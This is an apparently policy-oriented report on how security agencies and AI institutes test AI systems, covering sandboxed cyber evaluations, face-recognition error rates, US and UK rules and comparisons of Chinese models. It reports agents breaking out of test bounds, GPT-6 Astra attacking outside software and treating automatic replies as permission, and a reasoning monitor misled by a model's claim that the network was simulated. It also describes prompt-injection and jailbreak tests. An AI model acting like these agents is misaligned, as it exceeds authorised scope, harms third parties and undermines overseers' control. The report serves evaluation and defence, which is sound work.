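Testers give models internet access because real attackers have it. Irregular argues that a test without it is less realistic and may miss a danger that appears after release. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". The two positions can be partly reconciled because few tests need the whole internet. An agent mostly needs software, manuals and public information about its target, and testers can supply much of this without a live connection.

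The safest arrangement is a sealed sandbox with the necessary tools already inside. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes this the default for every outside organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. However, testers have to guess which tools an agent will need, and a model that fails only because a program is missing gets too low a score. Testers can limit this error by checking the logs for failed downloads and adding the missing programs before the next run.

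Another option is to list the places an agent may contact and block the rest, as AISI's new network controls do. A site that only serves files is much less risky than one where an agent can publish something or write to people. Allowing downloads but not posting would probably have prevented most of what AISI's agents did in July.

Testers can also simulate the outside world. Anthropic ran some tests in which a second language model produced the results of every command, so no command reached a real machine. AISI's September finding that GPT-6 Astra makes unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that others will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models also came from simulations. Simulation lets testers study the worst behaviour deliberately and safely, but a model may recognise that the environment isn't real. In one replica of the summer's incidents, Mythos 5 took a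 severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30% of runs. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real networks.

If a test needs the live internet, someone has to be able to stop it in time. Anthropic now considers such tests case by case, based on whether it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. Irregular points out that this is difficult in a cyber test because the logs are full of attacks the model is supposed to make, and ordinary monitoring tools flag them all. The monitor therefore has to know which actions are in scope.

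A monitor's reliability also depends on what it reads. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on transcripts of the incidents, those that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the network as simulated. A fixed rule about which addresses an agent may contact isn't affected by the agent's reasoning, so it makes sense to have one as a backup to any monitor that interprets what it reads.

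An evaluation body could also run its internet tests with the model's filters on and its unfiltered tests in a sealed sandbox. Anthropic found that the filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents. With this split, however, the body would never see what a skilled attacker could do with both an unfiltered model and internet access.

Better instructions make a test only slightly less realistic, and every test should have them. Anthropic advises testers to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment that may be false. Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that can't solve a task as intended tend to look for other ways. Instructions make agents less likely to go out of bounds but don't rule it out. Some of AISI's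 agents did so even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

Before a series of runs, Anthropic also wants testers to have the model itself look for holes in the sandbox, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model must stop and report any way out it finds. Anthropic recommends testing at length because a series may involve thousands of runs, and one attempt that finds no way out is weak evidence that the sandbox will hold.

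Evaluators with a few days of access before a release don't have time to do all of this. They can do most of the work in advance by keeping one well-tested environment ready and changing only the task inside it, although developers may learn to train for a familiar environment.

The British government has started to involve bodies other than AISI in the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department responsible for digital policy would develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving agents. He also promised amendments to a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

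Anthropic's rules affect government evaluators' independence as well as their safety. A developer that supplies a model without safeguards has good reason to set conditions on its use, especially after a tester's mistake has harmed others. But if the developer also helps decide whether a test may use the internet, it has some control over how hard the test can be. A government body would be in a better position if it had its own containment rules, strict enough to satisfy developers, and had someone outside the testing team check that staff followed them.

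## Testing the AI systems that security agencies use

Evaluators who test a purchased system answer a narrower question than those who run a cyber range, because they know who will use the system, what material they will give it and what decisions it will inform. They can therefore measure how often it goes wrong in that job. The agency first defines the task and the user, and decides how much error it can accept. Evaluators test the system on the agency's own data and then with the people who will operate it, and an official approves it for a stated use. The agency then monitors the system and retests it after each update.

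### The task and the acceptable error

A border agency that wants airport cameras to pick out wanted people has to specify how many people are on its watchlist, how good their photographs are, where the cameras will be, and who receives an alert. "Face recognition" alone is too vague a description to test against. An officer who responds by checking a passport can work with more false alerts than one ordered to make an arrest.

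The agency then needs limits on two kinds of error, because the system can miss a wanted person or flag an innocent one. Matching software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the agency chooses the score that triggers an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but more misses. A vendor can therefore report a low rate of either error by accepting a higher rate of the other.

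Even good figures for both can mislead. Say 100,000 travellers pass the cameras and 10 of them are wanted. The system catches 90% of the wanted people and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Even with a low false alarm rate, only about one alert in 12 is right, because innocent travellers outnumber wanted ones by almost 10,000 to one. The share of wanted people in the crowd, called the base rate, depends on the airport and the watchlist, so the vendor can't supply it.

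A better hit rate hardly helps. In a NIST test, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, at the same 0.1% false alarm rate, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). At that hit rate, the airport would catch practically all 10 wanted people and still stop about 100 innocent ones. A stricter setting might help more. If it cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% and reduced the hits from nine to eight, the agency would get about 10 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would be correct.

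The agency should decide whether to accept one more missed suspect in exchange for 90 fewer wrongful stops. At five minutes each, 100 false alerts take more than eight hours of officers' time, and each one involves an innocent member of the public. Officials should set the limits before they see any vendor's scores, or they will be tempted to accept whatever their preferred product achieves.

### What NIST's face recognition tests provide

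An agency can build on existing tests of face recognition software, which NIST has run for many years. Any developer can submit an algorithm for free. NIST runs it on photographs that developers have never had access to and publishes the error rates with the developers' names.

NIST's face recognition tests have become much larger. A 2014 report covered searches of a database of 1.6 million people. The 2018 evaluation used more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people, and NIST called it the largest public and independent test of face recognition to date. That November, NIST published results for 127 algorithms from 41 developers, which it considered a substantial majority of the industry. By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to a related test of comparing one photograph with another, according to Biometric Update.

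The test photographs are sealed, so developers can't train on them. NIST runs every algorithm through the same software interface, but it sees only the algorithms' outputs, so NIST (2020) can't describe how they work. NIST names the developers when it publishes results, which makes it hard for a vendor to quote a flattering figure from its own laboratory. Developers got technical feedback between the three phases of the 2018 evaluation. This probably helped the whole field improve, but it also gave developers some chance to tune their products to the test.

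The one-to-one test reports how many true pairs an algorithm misses when it wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in a million. That rate is closely related to the airport's 0.1%. When the system compares a traveller with 1,000 people on a watchlist, it has 1,000 chances of a false match, so the chance of at least one is about 1,000 × 0.000001, or 0.1%. If the agency doubles the list, false alerts roughly double too, even with the same software. Picture quality matters as much as list size. An algorithm from the company Iris ID missed about 1.1% of true pairs when it compared border photographs with each other, and ranked 112th in the category.

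NIST has also run tests closer to an agency's needs. According to NIST, a 2021 evaluation for travel and immigration used image data from the Department of Homeland Security and had the support of the US border agency. But NIST tests software on stored images, not on live systems with a person in the loop, such as border gates. An agency can use the published error rates to draw up a shortlist, but then has to test the candidates itself.

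### The agency's own data

For the airport, this means photographs taken by its own cameras in its own lighting, with volunteers of known identity playing the wanted people. Evaluators should withhold these images from the vendors, as NIST does. They should also count errors separately by age, sex and ethnic group, since a low average error rate can hide a high rate for one group.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, argues in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* that the Pentagon should run such tests before it awards a contract. At that stage, several vendors are still competing, and a poor score can change the decision. After the award, a poor score usually leads to an argument about who pays for the repair.

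The number of trials evaluators need depends on the failure rate they want to rule out. The earlier formula for a run of failures also works for a run of successes, so a system with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Evaluators who see no failures in *n* trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. They need about 300 trials without a failure to show a rate under 1%, and about 3,000 innocent faces without an alert to show that the cameras flag fewer than one innocent traveller in 1,000.

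If the system fails once, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. One failure in 300 trials therefore shows only that the failure rate is under 1.6%, and testers would need about 475 trials with one failure to support the claim of 1%. They should fix the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials until the result looks good will sooner or later pass a bad system by luck.

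The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred photographs of the same 10 volunteers provide much less evidence than photographs of 300 different people, and trials in good conditions at midday don't show how well the system works on the night shift.

### Operators and approval

An operational test adds the people who use the system. Evaluators can compare officers alone, the software alone, and the two together, because the combination isn't always best. FAS cites an MIT study that found surprising gaps between the three. Users' distrust may also make a good system no more useful than a bad one. FAS describes a Pentagon research programme on autonomous air combat in which expert test pilots could override the software and often did so too early, because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

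At a border, the more common worry is that officers trust the system too much, and the design of the test can hide this. If half the alerts in a trial are genuine, officers learn to take alerts seriously. If only one in 12 is genuine, they may start to wave people through. The trial therefore needs a base rate close to the real one, which makes it long and rather dull for the officers.

The official who approves the system should approve it for a stated use. For the airport, the approval would name the software version, the alert setting, the largest permitted watchlist, the cameras, the trained users and the check an officer must make before detaining anyone. If it simply permitted "face recognition", another unit could run the same software on blurred street footage from a demonstration and truthfully say it was using an approved product. The approval should also state when it expires and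 which changes would cancel it.

### Why one test before fielding is no longer enough

A single operational test before full production works tolerably well for most military equipment, because a radar that passes the test is the same one that forces use for the next 20 years. AI vendors change their products much more often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by mid-November. When AISI ran both in the simulated company network described earlier, the median successful run took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, Help Net Security reported. Even an agency that had carefully evaluated the September model would have known little about the November model's speed.

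AISI's result does not exactly describe the product that customers bought. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

Performance can also decline while the software stays the same. Smugglers change their routes, a ministry issues a new form, or an airport replaces its lamps, and the model receives data unlike its training data. Engineers call this drift. Monitoring should catch it, but false alerts are easier to count than misses. In a face recognition system, officers check every alert, so the agency can count the false ones each week, but nobody notices a wanted person who walks past without an alert. To measure misses, the agency has to keep sending volunteers whose faces are on the watchlist past the cameras,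 without telling the officers when.

Besides monitoring their AI systems, agencies need a plan for serious incidents. In October 2026, the NSA, CAISI and other agencies published advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents (NSA, 2026).

Retesting takes so much analyst time that agencies will be tempted to skip it. If an analyst needs 10 minutes to check each answer, 300 trials take 50 hours, and every update requires repeating them. Freezing the tested version would avoid this, but the agency would miss security fixes and fall behind what its opponents use. A more workable plan is to run a short fixed set of tasks after every update and repeat the full test if the results change by more than a set margin.

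The short test should compare the old and new versions task by task. Both might score 94%, yet the new version could fail on documents that the old one handled well. Analysts who have learned where the old version goes wrong would then check the wrong places. FAS notes that experts have not agreed on how often to repeat benchmarks on a system in use, and recommends that the Pentagon study the question.

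The National Academies committee that studied the US Air Force in 2023 recommended that the service appoint a senior official to champion the testing of AI systems. The Pentagon has since taken real but piecemeal steps. In February 2024 it began a pilot with the company Scale AI to develop benchmarks for defence. After Pete Hegseth became Defense Secretary in 2025, FAS still found the work too ad hoc and too dependent on vendors, with no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks. Hegseth halved the operational test office in May 2025. The March 2026 call to industry for a common evaluation harness covered part of the standard process that the committee had found missing.

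### Language models and agents

Face recognition is relatively easy to score, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Summaries of captured documents are harder to score, because a language model can leave out the one sentence that mattered, invent a date, or summarise the same document well on one run and poorly on the next. Evaluators need analysts to mark a sample by hand and count omissions and inventions separately, and they should run each document through the model several times. A public benchmark of general knowledge is a poor substitute for this testing. FAS suggests measuring accuracy on the specific task, speed when decisions are urgent, performance under stress, and compliance with the rules of engagement for the relevant theatre.

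Having too few test trials becomes a serious problem when a model does many small tasks. If a model gets through 3,000 test tasks without a particular failure, the 3/*n* rule shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An agency that uses the model for 100,000 tasks a day could still see nearly 100 such failures in that time.

Hostile inputs matter more to security agencies than to most customers, because analysts at these agencies deliberately give their AI systems material from opponents. A document on a seized laptop could contain text telling the AI system to ignore certain names or send files elsewhere. Many language models don't reliably separate the material they are reading from the instructions they should follow. Testers therefore plant such text in realistic documents and count how often the system follows it.

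In July 2025, CAISI tested a complete product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team, which included specialists in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, found two new security flaws but at first thought other protections would keep attackers from using them. The team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through what it reads, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using in that session and posed as the user on other websites. Testing only the model or only the software would probably have missed this.

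The developer's own figures are some help. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists planted instructions significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison doesn't give an agency a rate to compare with its limit. A rate measured on web pages may also be a poor guide to the rate on captured documents in another language.

### Staying within authorised scope

Evaluators also have to measure whether an agent does only what its operator authorised. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested on cyber tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the goal (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra solely on whether it took unauthorised actions. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues,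 2026) describes the design.

The researchers tested whether a model would leave a cybersecurity exercise and attack outside software that its target happened to use. They had a language model write 100 scenarios, modelled partly on the summer's incidents. In each, the tested model had a difficult exercise with a named target, its earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the whole environment. AISI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns.

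GPT-6 Astra tried to slip malicious code into an outside project in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was stuck at an earlier stage, so a longer test might have produced higher figures.

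AISI then took the 10 scenarios that had produced the most of this behaviour in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. After this change, the model attacked outside targets in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. With so few runs, the remaining rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the runs came from only 10 scenarios.

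The model's requests for permission may be the most useful finding for agencies. In the same 10 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. No person was there, and the harness always replied automatically that the model should carry on using its best judgement. In 44% of runs the model treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. An agency that runs agents overnight with a similar automatic reply would be approving actions that no officer had considered.

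The main weakness of the test is that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified going ahead on the grounds that they were not. But it also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the errors it claimed to have spotted did not exist. Souly and colleagues think the simulation may have contributed to the behaviour, but they still find it worrying because the model broke its instructions either way.

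The 29.2% figure also doesn't predict how often an agent would misbehave in an office. The researchers wrote scenarios that were likely to bring out this behaviour, and the public version of the model has filters that would probably have blocked much of it. OpenAI's own tests, in realistic browsing and workplace settings, found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take excessive access or bypass controls. The results are compatible, because an agent with an easy task has little reason to go beyond its scope. An agency should therefore include tasks that the agent can't complete by permitted means, such as a report that needs a database it has no right to open, and record whether it stops and reports the problem.

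### The rules in the United States and Britain

The main American rules on how national security agencies test the AI they use come from NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026. It replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024) describes how the earlier memorandum relied on NIST's civilian institute to test models before their release, starting with at least two within 180 days. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires agencies to assure that the AI they adopt has four properties, which section 6 defines. The tests in the table's last column are illustrations and don't come from the memorandum.

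| Property | Definition | A test that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Repeated trials on ordinary agency material |
| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended conditions | Poor pictures, missing data, hostile documents |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives | Whether a new limit in the instructions changes what it does |
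| Controllability | People can monitor it and take corrective action as needed | How quickly operators notice a fault and stop it |

Testing cannot prove performance "without failure", so each agency still has to choose an acceptable failure rate. The memorandum leaves the details to later documents. The Secretary of War, through the NSA Director, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The methods must cover "sustainment", or keeping a system working after it enters service. The White House reviews them before publication, and they may stay partly or wholly classified. A roadmap for computing resources should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

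Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This clause followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models, but it also covers ordinary updates. The seemingly commercial clause may matter just as much for testing, because an agency that has to approve each material change can retest the system first and refuse the update until the test is done. The contracts will have to specify whether a change to the vendor's filters or standing instructions counts as material.

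Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz read the memorandum differently in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires both speed and safeguards, and he describes an approach that brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. He wants Congress to put the assurance rules into law and pay for independent evaluation. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy and doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. For an evaluator, the more immediate concern is that in-house testing can mean testing by the same command that wants the AI system. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for lawful use but does not require anyone outside the buying agency to run the tests.

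Britain's Ministry of Defence published its directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) in November 2024. It applies the ministry's ethical principles, including reliability and the reduction of bias and harm, throughout a system's life, and requires defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI. Like the American memorandum, it leaves each programme to turn general duties into specific error rates.

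### Civil liberties and the case for speed

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil-liberties group, criticizes NSPM-11 for removing safeguards on AI. The framework that came with the 2024 memorandum prohibited certain uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) finds nothing comparable in the new text. EPIC also objects to NSPM-11's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections in the United States also cover noncitizens.

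The criticism affects testing because an accuracy test can't determine which uses are acceptable. In the airport example, a system that meets its specification can still stop 100 innocent people for every nine suspects, and agencies need some other basis for deciding whether that is acceptable and whether to scan travellers' faces at all. A list of prohibited uses settles the second question before testing starts, and a list of high-impact uses identifies the systems that need the long, expensive tests. Some of these provisions may return, because NSPM-11 called for a new governance policy by early September that should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due at the same time, so outsiders may not learn how many have returned.

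The administration argues that caution has drawbacks too. NSPM-11 states that earlier rules slowed adoption while competitors deployed AI for military and intelligence purposes, and it tells agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their staff. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) cites surging demand inside the agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the memorandum a decisive shift from governance first to adoption first. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomes the memorandum on behalf of an advocacy group, partly because it expands technical talent.

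The argument against lengthy testing has merit. If an agency takes three months to test a model and the vendor replaces it every three months, the agency's staff will always work with an obsolete one. Staff who are kept waiting may also paste sensitive text into a public chatbot. Analysts who work without a tool make mistakes too, and nobody measures those. But the argument is strongest for tools whose errors a user can easily see and correct, such as a program that drafts routine letters. It is much weaker for a system whose mistakes lead to a detention or an air strike, because the person harmed can't correct them.

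An agency could reasonably approve the letter-writing program after testing it for a few days on the agency's own documents, but require a full operator trial before using the airport cameras. To do this consistently, agencies need to agree on which uses require the full trial. The 2024 framework that NSPM-11 rescinded had specified those uses.

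## Testing the AI systems that security agencies face

When the system belongs to someone else, the evaluator has no specification to test it against. The evaluator has to work out who might use the system and what they want to do, then measure whether the system helps them do it better than the tools they already have.

### From a threat to a test

Most benchmarks measure whether a model can complete particular tasks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a test of dangerous capability should instead measure how a model changes a credible route to harm. Under this approach, the evaluator names the harmful outcome, the attacker and the means the attacker already has. The evaluator then finds the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens, and measures the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required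 expertise.

For example, suppose a criminal gang breaks into hospital networks and demands money. Each year it buys 200 stolen logins, which get it into 200 networks. Only one member knows how to get from an ordinary login to control of a whole network, and this takes her a week per network, so the gang attacks about 50 hospitals a year. The other members have time to negotiate with about 80 victims a year.

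The gang already has four times as many logins as it can use, so a model that writes better phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) would hardly help it. A model that could take over a network in a few hours would remove the bottleneck, but the number of attacks would rise only from 50 to 80, because the negotiators would become the next limit. If the model could also negotiate, the number would rise to 200. Evaluators who scored each skill separately would miss this, so they should start with the attacker's whole operation.

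Evaluators should therefore test the takeover of the network. They could have three groups try to take control of the same simulated hospital network: specialists with their usual tools, less skilled hackers with their usual tools, and a second group of equally skilled hackers who also have the model. The difference in success between the two less skilled groups is the uplift from the model, and comparing the assisted group with the specialists shows how close the model comes to replacing an expert. Officials could decide beforehand to warn hospitals if the assisted group took control at least half as often as the specialists.

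Trials with people are slow, so it makes sense to run the model alone first. If the model takes over the network without help, a trial with people adds little, because any member of the gang could start the model. If the model fails, the trial is still necessary, because a person might get it past the step where it got stuck.

The same test would be a poor guide to a foreign intelligence service, which has plenty of specialists and wants to stay hidden for months. To assess that threat, evaluators should count every alert the intruder sets off and treat a noisy success as a failure. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, does not penalize alerts, so its results apply better to the gang than to an intelligence service. AI may help an intelligence service mostly by letting its specialists attack many more targets at once.

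### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Western evaluators can test Chinese open-weight models more easily than other rival systems. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, publish the results, and assess both foreign influence and how widely people use these models.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. DeepSeek was furthest behind in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more. The gap in security was larger. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (wording a request to get round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on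 the American models to follow planted instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away their users' passwords.

CAISI has since tested four more Chinese models, the last of them together with AISI.

| Model | Tested or published | Compared with | Main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark |
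| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek models | The best Chinese model until then, but only modestly ahead of DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026 |
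| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks, far below the newest American models |

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) describes how it turned scores on many benchmarks into one measure. It borrowed a method from exam marking called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

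*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the successes and failures. Because the estimates account for difficulty, CAISI can compare models that took partly different tests. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times the odds. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

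By DeepSeek's own published results, the model was only about two months behind the best American ones. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any scores, and two of them used questions that the developer was unlikely to have seen. On one of these, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the three mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 led by at most three points. A customer who read only the company's figures would have misjudged the gap.

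CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran the model on its own servers, which also kept its questions away from the developer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with public jailbreaks. But it never refused on 10 tasks that asked it to build a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) step by step, without a stated malicious purpose. Someone with the weights can also train the model not to refuse, so a determined user could get at least as much help as these results show.

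### Kimi K3 and the objections to such comparisons

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their findings a week later. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built around 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

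A gap of a few points on this benchmark means little, since CAISI's July report had given GLM-5.2 a different score, 21.4%. The models ranked similarly on the simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain the gap.

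One objection to these comparisons is that the Commerce Department promotes American industry and also evaluates that industry's competitors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the 2025 results by announcing that "American AI dominates". The choice of what to publish adds to the suspicion of bias. Officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, but the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so the halt evidently had exceptions for at least two Chinese models.

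CAISI's published figures are less one-sided than Lutnick's remarks. In 2025, it found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026, it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI explained how it chose that equivalent, so readers can dispute the choice.

The test conditions are another difficulty. For capability tests, American developers switched off the filters around their models, which is fair when the aim is to measure the most each model can do. For the security tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left the American filters on and added none to the Chinese models. This matches how a customer might run an open-weight model without extra protection, but CAISI acknowledges that a customer of Z.ai's own service might get different results.

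The comparisons also mix information for buyers with information about threats. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. That matters to a company choosing a chatbot, but not to a hospital under attack. For the hospital, a model's rank matters less than whether it is good enough to break in. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has initial access, even though it trails the American models.

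### How far open-weight models trail

The ranking is more useful for estimating how long defenders have to prepare. When a closed model becomes good at hacking, its developer can restrict who uses it, watch for misuse and withdraw it. None of these measures works once anyone can download an equally good model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, as it had said it would.

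AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how far open models trail closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

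AISI based its headline estimate of four to seven months on these results. But on the main simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even at release. The estimate therefore fits the best open model better than open models in general. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

CAISI's eight-month figure and AISI's five-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro are compatible, because CAISI averaged over five subjects while AISI's short tasks covered only cyber skills. Both institutes rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's.

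AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them, whereas an attacker could spend weeks adapting one model to one kind of target. Open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the extra attempts may partly make up for its lower ability.

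AISI warns against using the estimate to predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose abilities jumped sharply in April 2026. Kimi K3's result suggests that open models had not caught up by July. The model averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI had recorded for Opus 4.6, a February model, and below Mythos Preview's 22.

### Weapons-related knowledge

A model that answers expert questions about biology may or may not help a beginner do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in the summer of 2025 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble virology work with both medical and harmful uses. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet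 alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no significant benefit on this main measure, but it was too small to rule one out. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With success rates this low, a trial would need roughly 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

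The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

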